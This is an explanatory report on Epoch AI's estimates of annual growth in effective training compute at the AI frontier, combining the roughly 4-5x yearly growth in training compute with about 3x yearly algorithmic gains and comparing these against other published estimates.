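# Epoch AI's estimates of the annual growth in effective training compute at the AI frontier

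## What is effective training compute, and how is its yearly growth calculated?

Effective training compute measures the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, counting better training methods as if they were extra computation. It grows because developers use more computation to train their largest models every year and researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with less. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose estimates are widely quoted, estimates that computation grows 4 to 5 times a year and that better methods give a gain of about 3 times a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 12 to 15 times a year, often rounded to "10 times or more".

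A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). During training, a developer repeatedly runs text through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output), and each adjustment takes additions and multiplications. Epoch estimates that training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (March 2023). In Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) used 333 such estimates and recommended summarizing recent growth as a factor of 4 to 5 per year.

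A raw count of operations doesn't measure how well the developer used them. Two teams can use the same number and end up with models of different quality because one team has a better design or better data. To measure that difference, researchers compare how much training compute each method needs to reach the same performance. Suppose last year's method needs 300 units of compute to reach some score and this year's needs 100. If the saving is the same at the larger scale, a developer with 300 units can now train a model that would have taken 900 units a year ago.

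Epoch estimates a roughly threefold saving in compute each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the rate with a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

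The 900 units in the example are the developer's effective training compute. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, gives the formula as the gain in compute efficiency times the training compute. Epoch's economists use the same idea in GATE, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. According to GATE's documentation, a developer should be indifferent between doubling software efficiency and doubling computation, so efficiency has the unit "effective FLOP per FLOP". The accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), describes effective compute as a simplification that neglects many features of algorithmic progress.

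Ho and colleagues build the idea into a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's loss (how badly it predicts the next piece of text) from its size and its training data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants. Training takes roughly 6ND operations. Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective versions that grow exponentially with the calendar, even when the real N and D stand still, and effective compute follows from those. If the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every T months, then a training run of C operations in year Y is worth

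$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times 2^{\,12(Y - Y_0)/T}$$

operations by the standards of a reference year Y₀. A different reference year changes the number of effective operations but not their growth rate. The concept predates this work, and Ho and colleagues credit Hernandez and Brown, who used it for image recognition in 2020, as well as later work by Erdil and Besiroglu and by Davidson.

Model performance improves less than proportionally with effective compute. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI set the exponents α and β at 0.34 and 0.28. With those values, a twelvefold increase in compute, split evenly between parameters and data, shrinks the two reducible terms of the loss by about 34 and 29 per cent.

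### From two rates to one

Suppose a developer's training compute grows from 100 units to 400 in a year while methods improve threefold. Each unit now does the work of three old ones, so effective compute grows from 100 units to 1,200. The growth rates multiply because the better methods apply to every operation, including the added ones. Of the 1,100 units of growth, 300 come from the added compute alone, 200 from using better methods on the original compute, and 600 from using those methods on the added compute.

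Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes the two sources easier to compare. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), 4 times a year is 0.60 and 3 times a year is 0.48, and their sum, 1.08, is 12 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this form:

$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log C}\left(\frac{d\log C}{dt} + \frac{d\log A}{dt}\right)$$

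Y is a measure of capability (in that paper, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete), C is physical compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency. The expression in brackets is the growth rate of effective compute, and the term in front of it converts that growth into capability.

Authors quote these rates in three units, so identical estimates can look different. A yearly growth factor of g is equivalent to a doubling time of 12/log₂(g) months, or log₁₀(g) orders of magnitude a year.

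| Quantity | Times per year | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, lower rate | 4 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Training compute, upper rate | 5 | 5.2 | 0.70 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, rounded | 3 | 7.6 | 0.48 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, exact 8-month halving | 2.83 | 8.0 | 0.45 |
| Effective compute, 4 × 3 | 12 | 3.3 | 1.08 |
| Effective compute, 5 × 3 | 15 | 3.1 | 1.18 |
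| Effective compute, as often quoted | 10 | 3.6 | 1.00 |

So effective compute doubles about every three months. Doubling times are combined by adding their reciprocals. For example, doubling times of 6 months and 7.6 months combine to give one of about 3.3 months, since 1/6 + 1/7.6 is about 1/3.3.

The threefold rate is rounded. An exact halving every eight months gives 2 to the power 12/8, or 2.83 times a year, which lowers the combined range from 12–15 to 11–14. For most purposes, such differences hardly matter over a single year, but they grow with compounding. Three years of growth at 12 times a year multiply effective compute by about 1,700, while three years at 15 times a year multiply it by about 3,400.

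### Who has multiplied them

Epoch publishes yearly growth rates for training compute and algorithmic progress but does not appear to publish their product. Its June 2024 dashboard, *Machine Learning Trends*, listed the two under separate headings. Its November 2026 dashboard, *Trends in AI*, puts growth in training compute at 5 times a year and gives no combined figure. Sevilla and Roldán do not multiply their rate by algorithmic progress either. The figure of 12 to 15 therefore comes from multiplying Epoch's two rates, and nobody at Epoch seems to have fitted it to data directly.

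Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch, extended their estimates over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, starting from the earliest model in their data whose training compute they knew. They estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while physical compute grew about a million times. The product is 22 billion, and its ninth root gives growth of 14 times a year. This is within the range of 12 to 15 times a year, but it is weak confirmation, because the algorithmic part comes from the same study as the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and they never observed a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, in their data.

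The million-fold increase in physical compute is also approximate. Ho and colleagues derive it from a doubling "roughly every 6 months", but doubling exactly every six months for nine years gives 18 doublings, or an increase of about 260,000 times. A million-fold increase takes about 20 doublings, or one every 5.4 months, which is within the range of 5 to 6 months given in the study behind the figure, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022).

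A chart in the conference version of the paper seems to use a different value for the growth in physical compute than the text does. Ho and colleagues label the chart with two quantities, 2.2 × 10⁴ and 1.7 × 10⁷. The smaller is plainly the 22,000-fold growth from algorithms. The larger, 17 million, is almost certainly the growth in physical compute. If it were the total, physical compute would have grown less than 800-fold in nine years, which is implausibly little. The larger figure also fits the paper's remark that physical compute accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the scaling. Measured in logarithms, 17 million gives a share of 62.5 per cent, while one million gives only 58 per cent. With 22,000-fold growth from algorithms over nine years, the combined rate is 12 times a year if physical compute grew by a factor of 260,000, 14 if it grew by a million, and 19 if it grew by 17 million.

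Epoch had multiplied physical and algorithmic growth before, in the 2023 forecasting model whose exponents appear above. The model is part of Epoch's Direct Approach, a method that uses scaling laws to bound how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For each future year, Epoch AI multiplies the money available for a training run by the operations that a dollar buys. The result is "physical FLOP". A further multiplication by the algorithmic gain since the start of the forecast gives "effective FLOP", which is the physical compute that the same performance would have required without any improvement in algorithms. The model counts transformative AI as achievable once

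$$A_t \, I_t \, F_t > T$$

where A is the algorithmic multiplier, I is investment, F is FLOP per dollar and T is the requirement.

This model does not yield a single yearly rate because Epoch assumed that growth would slow. Spending growth slows as spending nears a maximum share of world output, and the algorithmic multiplier levels off as it nears its own limit. Epoch took the starting rate for algorithms from image recognition, 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5 times) a year, and adjusted it for how well it might carry over to other kinds of AI. A constant rate of 12 to 15 times a year describes a past trend, and Epoch's forecasters did not assume that such a trend could continue indefinitely.

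In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) multiply Epoch's estimates of yearly growth, 4.5 times for compute and 3 times for algorithms, and report that effective training compute is growing "over 10x per year" (the exact product is 13.5). This figure covers pre-training, the general first stage of training on large amounts of text. To include improvements made after that stage, they multiply by a further 3 times a year, an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic, and get more than 30. They caution against projecting performance over many orders of magnitude from growth in compute or algorithms alone, because the two complement each other.

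MacAskill and Moorhouse also apply this calculation to GPT-2 and GPT-4. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much physical compute as GPT-2. Four years of threefold algorithmic gains would multiply that by about 80, but they think this is too high, because GPT-3 seems to have brought no major algorithmic innovation over GPT-2 and GPT-4 had reportedly finished training by August 2022, well before its release. They settle on an algorithmic gain of 5 to 50 times and a total gain of 100,000 to a million times, rounded up from the 50,000 to 500,000 that their own factors give. Growth of 15 times a year for four years would give about 50,000, the low end of the unrounded range. Most of the excess over that figure comes from physical compute, which grew about 10 times a year between these two models, faster than at the frontier as a whole.

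The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a fivefold yearly increase in training compute and a yearly gain of 2 to 6 times from algorithms. Multiplying the two gives a yearly increase in effective training compute of 10 to 30 times.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split growth in physical compute into two factors. Computing power per dollar improves 1.5 times a year and investment in hardware grows 2.5 times, which gives 3.75 when multiplied, a little under Epoch's range of 4 to 5. Multiplying by 3 for algorithmic progress gives 11.25, which they round down to 10, a conservative figure at the lower end of published estimates. They also measure a slightly different quantity. Theirs covers everything the world's stock of AI chips could do, including running finished models, whereas Epoch's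 range describes the training of individual models.

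## How fast is the compute used to train frontier models growing?

Epoch's estimate that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year comes from a database of individual models. When a developer publishes the size of its model and the amount of training text, Epoch can calculate the compute directly. Leading developers now publish much less, so Epoch has to infer the compute for many of the largest models.

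Epoch estimated the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, in two ways, which its director, Jaime Sevilla, described in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. First, Epoch guessed how many of its own AI chips Google had used and for how long, and multiplied these by the chips' speed to get a number of operations. Second, it used Gemini Ultra's published scores on benchmarks (standard tests). It extrapolated from the scores of earlier models with known compute to the compute at which a model should score as well as Gemini Ultra. The two estimates were similar, and Epoch settled on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Sevilla said could be off by a factor of five.

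An error that large would badly distort a growth rate calculated from just two models. Compute grew by a factor of 4.3 a year from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) to Gemini Ultra. That factor would be 2.7 if Gemini Ultra took a fifth of the estimated compute, and 6.7 if it took five times as much. A line fitted to hundreds of models is less sensitive because errors partly cancel, unless they are in the same direction. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased, but the benchmark method could introduce a bias, since a model that scores well because of better algorithms will appear to have used more compute than it did.

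Epoch AI labels a record "confident" if its estimate is probably within a factor of 3, "likely" if within 10, and "speculative" if within 30. It dates models by their public release because outsiders seldom know when training began. Sevilla told Filan that models in internal testing might be two to four times larger than public ones. If training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, those models would be about five months to a year ahead.

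### The fits behind "4 to 5 times"

Sevilla and Roldán fitted exponential trends to several overlapping groups of models released up to May 2024. A "notable" model has set a benchmark record, received more than 1,000 citations, come into wide use or been historically significant in some other way. A "frontier" model was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
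|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier models, after the slowdown | from about 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 |
| Frontier language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3 | 2.5–10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9 | 3.8–6.1 |
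| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1 | 4.8–10.1 |

Growth for frontier models slowed around 2018, which the single figure of 5.3 does not show. Sevilla and Roldán tentatively suggest that early researchers were using far less compute than they could have, so they could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Language models later followed a similar pattern, starting small, growing very fast, and slowing once they had caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds around 2020.

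The estimated growth rate after 2018 depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems from 2017. Both had unusually high compute in the 2024 data, most of it used to simulate games, and Sevilla and Roldán excluded them as untypical of modern machine learning. Including them makes the trend steeper before 2018 and flatter afterwards, which lowers the recent rate from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year (2.8 to 4.1). These figures assume that the trend line can change slope at the break but can't jump. If it can also jump, the recent rate is 4.4 times a year with the AlphaGo models and 4.8 without them.

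The disagreement may no longer exist. In a later version of its data, Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Google's translation system GNMT had used at least ten times as much as either a year earlier, so neither is an outlier by these figures.

The estimate also depends on how the frontier is defined. Counting the top 5 or top 20 models instead of the top 10 barely changes the long-run rate. But under Epoch's older definition, which picked out models well above the average for their time, Sevilla and Roldán estimate that compute has grown by a factor of 3.7 a year since 2010 (3.4 to 4.0) instead of 5.3.

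Epoch AI settled on growth of 4 to 5 times a year because most of the recent trends are in or near that range. Some models appear in several of the groups, so the agreement between trends is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were independent. Epoch also checked the range against the largest models of the time. Starting from GPT-3, it gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. For Gemini Ultra, it gives 4–8 × 10²⁵, compared with an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵.

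The fitted data included both models, so this wasn't a real forecast. Using only data from before June 2020, Sevilla and Roldán estimate growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. Those rates would have put GPT-4's training compute between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a nearly tenfold range that probably includes the true figure.

They also could not rule out that growth was speeding up. Using 428 notable models, the latest from September 2025, Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4.7 a year (4.3 to 5.2), although the headline on the same analysis gives 4.4.

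### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The compute of a training run depends mainly on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for frontier models since 2018. The ranges here run from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

- The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year (1.50 to 1.91).
- The length of training grew 1.53 times a year (1.37 to 1.71).
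- The speed of each chip grew 1.41 times a year (1.36 to 1.48).

On a logarithmic scale, about 40 per cent of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips. The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch finds for total compute in the same analysis, because Epoch has the chip count for some models and the duration for others. For models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. Developers may also be getting more out of each chip, since the share of peak speed they achieve rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch had data on this for only 22 models and left it out.

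Data on AI supercomputers fit this breakdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, reports that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, close to the 2.4 times from multiplying the growth in chip numbers by the growth in chip speed.

Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and improvement in chip performance per dollar. On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49 times a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of 5.2 times a year, about the same as the dashboard's rate for training compute, although the performance-per-dollar trend begins only in 2023.

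Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate. A developer who starts later has better chips and algorithms, and at some point can overtake one who started early and is still training. Epoch AI estimates that this happens when a run lasts about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2 times a year to about 2.7. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several sites.

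### From GPT-3 to Grok 4, and since

Epoch AI's dashboard currently shows training compute growing 5x per year since 2020 for language models in the top five by compute. In a separate summary, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The rate may not reflect much data from 2026. Epoch AI describes the total increase as roughly 10,000-fold, which would take 5.7 years at 5x per year, so a trend starting in early 2020 would end in late 2025.

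Comparing GPT-3 with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, gives a simple check on Epoch AI's estimate. Compute grew roughly 1,700-fold in 5.1 years, or by a factor of 4.3 per year, which is within Epoch's interval but nearer the lower end. Epoch estimated Grok 4's training resources (246 million hours on H100 chips, at a cost of about $490 million) from what it knew about Grok 3 and from xAI's often vague public statements. If the compute figure is too high or too low by a factor of three, the annual growth factor could be between 3.4 and 5.3. The same comparison using GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, gives a factor of about 4 per year.

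Growth of 4 times a year since GPT-3 would put the largest training run at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026, and growth of 5 times a year would put it at 10²⁸. As of September 2026, the largest known run listed by Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at a fifth to a twentieth of that size. If nobody has trained anything larger, average growth since GPT-3 has dropped to 3.1 times a year.

That is probably too pessimistic, because a developer can train a larger model without disclosing its compute. xAI is an obvious candidate. Willison (2026) quotes a May 2026 stock-market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models, stating that Grok 5 was in training at the Colossus II data center. Epoch AI estimates that site's capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, the whole site could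 complete 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven weeks and 10²⁸ in a little over six months. A run on the trend line is therefore physically possible. However, SpaceX also rents capacity there to Anthropic, and there seems to be no published compute figure for Grok 5.

Such runs were harder in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions a suggestion that xAI had already reached 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls it dubious. xAI's first Colossus was thought to be the only site large enough, so other companies would have had to link several data centers, which is less efficient.

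### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Improvements in post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour and reasoning, also gave OpenAI a reason not to train a larger model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier. Yafah Edelman and colleagues explain why in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then new methods of training models to reason made post-training far more productive, and tripling its compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. As a rough illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million on pre-training and the same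 $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Edelman and colleagues think the company lacked the time, post-training data and compute for experiments, and was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Their comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

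They expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then noticeably raise the total. They therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the prediction is hard to check without a public compute figure.

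The episode also shows that the largest models, which the 5-times figure tracks, are not necessarily the best ones. Edelman and colleagues note that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of less than 1.6 times a year.

### Can chip supply keep up?

Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. Juniewicz and You of Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

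If the world's supply of AI compute grows 2.5 times a year and the largest training run grows 4 to 5 times, the run's share of that supply grows 1.6 to 2 times a year, but it is still small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 per cent of the world total, which implies 11 to 17 million worldwide. Training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, about 0.2 per cent of what the world's chips could provide in a year at that total. Even if the share doubled every year, it would be under 2 per cent in 2028.

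Individual developers will be constrained sooner, because they need the same chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports, in a November 2026 finding, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. But developers can't outgrow the world's chip supply for long. The leading developers together use somewhat less than half of all AI compute, according to Epoch AI. If they started from half and their use grew 4x to 5x a year while supply grew 2.5x, they would be using all of it within 12 to 18 months. After that, chip production would have to speed up to sustain their growth, and capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

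The size of individual data centers is another constraint. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is equivalent to growing 3.3 times a year. Longer training runs can cover the gap between that rate and the 4 to 5 times a year at which training compute is growing until about 2027. After that, developers would have to build larger sites faster or train across several at once to keep up the pace.

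## How fast do better algorithms reduce the compute needed?

Epoch's threefold yearly rate for algorithmic progress comes from a statistical study of past language models. Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, drawn largely from newspapers. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They kept the 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, for which they knew the score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. Models from the same paper tend to share methods, so the main analysis includes at most three per paper, which removed about 50 more.

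A later model may have a lower loss because it is larger, because it trained on more text, or because its developers used better methods. To separate these, Ho and colleagues use the effective versions of N (parameters) and D (training text) described earlier, which grow at constant rates α′ and β′:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}$$

Putting these into the scaling law, and writing t for the number of years since the reference year Y₀, gives the equation that they fit to the data:

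$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}\,t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}\,t}$$

The exponent β measures how quickly the loss falls as the amount of text grows, and β_year how quickly it falls with time when the amount of text stays the same. Their ratio, β_year/β, is the growth rate β′ of effective data. The same holds for parameters, so the doubling times are

$$T_D = \frac{\beta}{\beta_{\text{year}}} \ln 2, \qquad T_N = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha_{\text{year}}} \ln 2, \qquad \frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

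T_C is the time better methods alone take to double effective compute, or equivalently to halve the compute needed for a fixed loss. For example, suppose β is 0.04 and β_year is 0.036, roughly the fitted values. A year of progress then lowers the data term as much as 1.3 doublings of the training text would, so effective data doubles about every nine months.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this equation. Some let the rate of progress differ between the three collections of text, for instance, and others let better methods change the exponents. They compared the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to all the models but one and then predicting the loss of the missing model. In their preferred version, A and B differ between collections but the exponents and rates of progress do not. It explains about 91 per cent of the variation in the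 held-out results. One other version predicted slightly better, but it has two more parameters and gives a separate rate for each collection. Most versions leave out E, which the data are too noisy to estimate well, and including it hardly changes the halving time. Versions with different or changing exponents did almost as well as the preferred one, so we can't tell from the data whether better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

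The steady rate is an average over uneven steps. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that it was worth as much as multiplying compute by 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, or about two years of progress at the average rate. They found no strong evidence that progress sped up or slowed down between 2012 and 2023, but their test could easily have missed a modest change.

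### Why the published intervals differ

Ho and colleagues published the study as a preprint in March 2024 and a revised version at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Both abstracts give a halving time of about eight months, but the interval around it widened from 5–14 months to 2–22 months.

| Result | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, abstract | 8 | 5–14 (95%) | 2.8 (1.8–5.3) |
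| Preprint, preferred version | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7 (1.8–6.4) |
| Preprint, ten best versions pooled | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.9 (1.6–256) |
| Conference, abstract | 8 | 2–22 (90%) | 2.8 (1.5–64) |
| Conference, preferred version | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9 (2.1–12.4) |
| Conference, versions pooled | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 (95%) | 3.0 (1.4–133) |

The interval seems to have widened mostly because the two abstracts quote different results. The preprint abstract's interval matches the one for the preferred version of the equation. The conference abstract's interval matches the pooled one, which also reflects disagreement between versions. Ho and colleagues had already reported a very wide pooled interval in the preprint. The conference abstract gives 2 to 22 months as a 90% interval, but the body of the paper labels the nearly identical pooled interval 95%.

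Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that the newer interval is wider because the data was updated. He added that Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, had found a bug in the code that made little difference to the numbers.

"Three times a year" is a rounded summary of central estimates that range from 2.7 to 3.9. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end of their intervals, where the compute needed would fall more than a hundredfold a year. The slow end, where it would fall about 1.5-fold a year, is harder to dismiss.

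The study covers only pre-training and measures only how well models predict text. It cannot distinguish better algorithms from better data, because cleaner training text would lower the loss just as a better design would, so Epoch now calls the combined gain "software progress". The study's data end in 2023. Epoch does not seem to have published a newer official estimate, since its November 2026 dashboard gives growth rates for training compute and chips but none for algorithms.

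### Estimates from benchmarks and task length

Predicting Wikipedia articles is some distance from what people now use language models for. Harder benchmarks are closer, but models soon score near the maximum on them, so no single benchmark gives a long record. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, such that a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then relate capability C to training compute F:

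$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k measures how much capability extra compute brings, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within a family gives an estimate of k, because a developer usually trains a whole family with the same methods. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averages 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year's improvement in algorithms and data therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

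This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. If extra compute brings little capability, more of the improvement must come from better software. The Llama 2 family alone gives an estimate of about 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. Taken together, the intervals for the three families run from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

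They also tried other methods:

- Following the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable models, gives 9 times a year.
- Including distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, gives 5 times a year.
- Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so compute gets credit for some of the software gains.
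- An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20 times a year (95% interval 7 to 40), but it has the same difficulty in separating the two.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, uses a different measure of capability, the "time horizon" estimated by the nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculate how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed growth in time horizons, then divide by the growth in physical compute. They estimate a software gain of 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 37.

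Their inputs can be combined in a rough calculation. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. Within a model family, the time horizon grows roughly as training compute to the power 0.45. To match the growth in time horizons, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of about 14 a year. If physical compute grew by a factor of 4, software would have to supply the remaining factor of 3.4. The power of 0.45 comes from just two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so the result has the same weakness as the *Rosetta Stone* estimate.

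### Catching up with the frontier

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calls this "catch-up" progress. For each of a series of score thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks, he identified the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly reduction in compute.

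The median across thresholds is a 16-fold reduction per year for 2023 to 2025. An average using Scher's own weights is almost 60-fold. Based on both figures and earlier work, he estimates a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model generates much more text while working out its answers, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets some of the saving in training.

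Results for individual thresholds range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, because each line is based on only a few models. One inefficient model at the start can also make progress look far too fast. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year. Scher leaves Grok 4 out of the main analysis because its compute estimate is too uncertain. When he also removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is more trustworthy.

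Calculating effective compute at the frontier requires knowing how much compute older methods would have needed to match today's best models, and usually nobody has trained such a model with those methods. Catch-up progress is the wrong rate to use in this calculation. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train on the leading model's outputs and already know that its capability is achievable. Scher notes that it could also be slower, because if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms there could replace a very large amount of it. His figures are more useful for predicting how soon a capability will spread to developers with less compute.

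### Why post-training is hard to include

Benchmark scores and time horizons reflect post-training as well as pre-training, so the later estimates include some of the benefits of post-training. They cannot properly measure its efficiency, because developers publish very little about how much compute it uses. Scher's compute figures mostly leave out post-training. He thinks this matters little, since post-training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, but Grok 4 is an exception and later models may be too.

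In the newsletter, Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10 times on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and another that single post-training techniques usually bring gains of 5 to 30 times. These are one-off gains, so converting them into a yearly rate requires knowing how often such methods appear.

Ho's best guess is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, including post-training, by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He presents this as a personal judgement that could easily change.

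| Estimate | Measure of performance | Times per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 | 1–50 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of software tasks | 3.5 | 1.9–37 |
| Scher, median (catch-up) | Index of ten benchmarks | 16 | 2–200, around an overall view of 20 |
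| Ho, personal guess, 2026 | All training | 10 | 2–50 |

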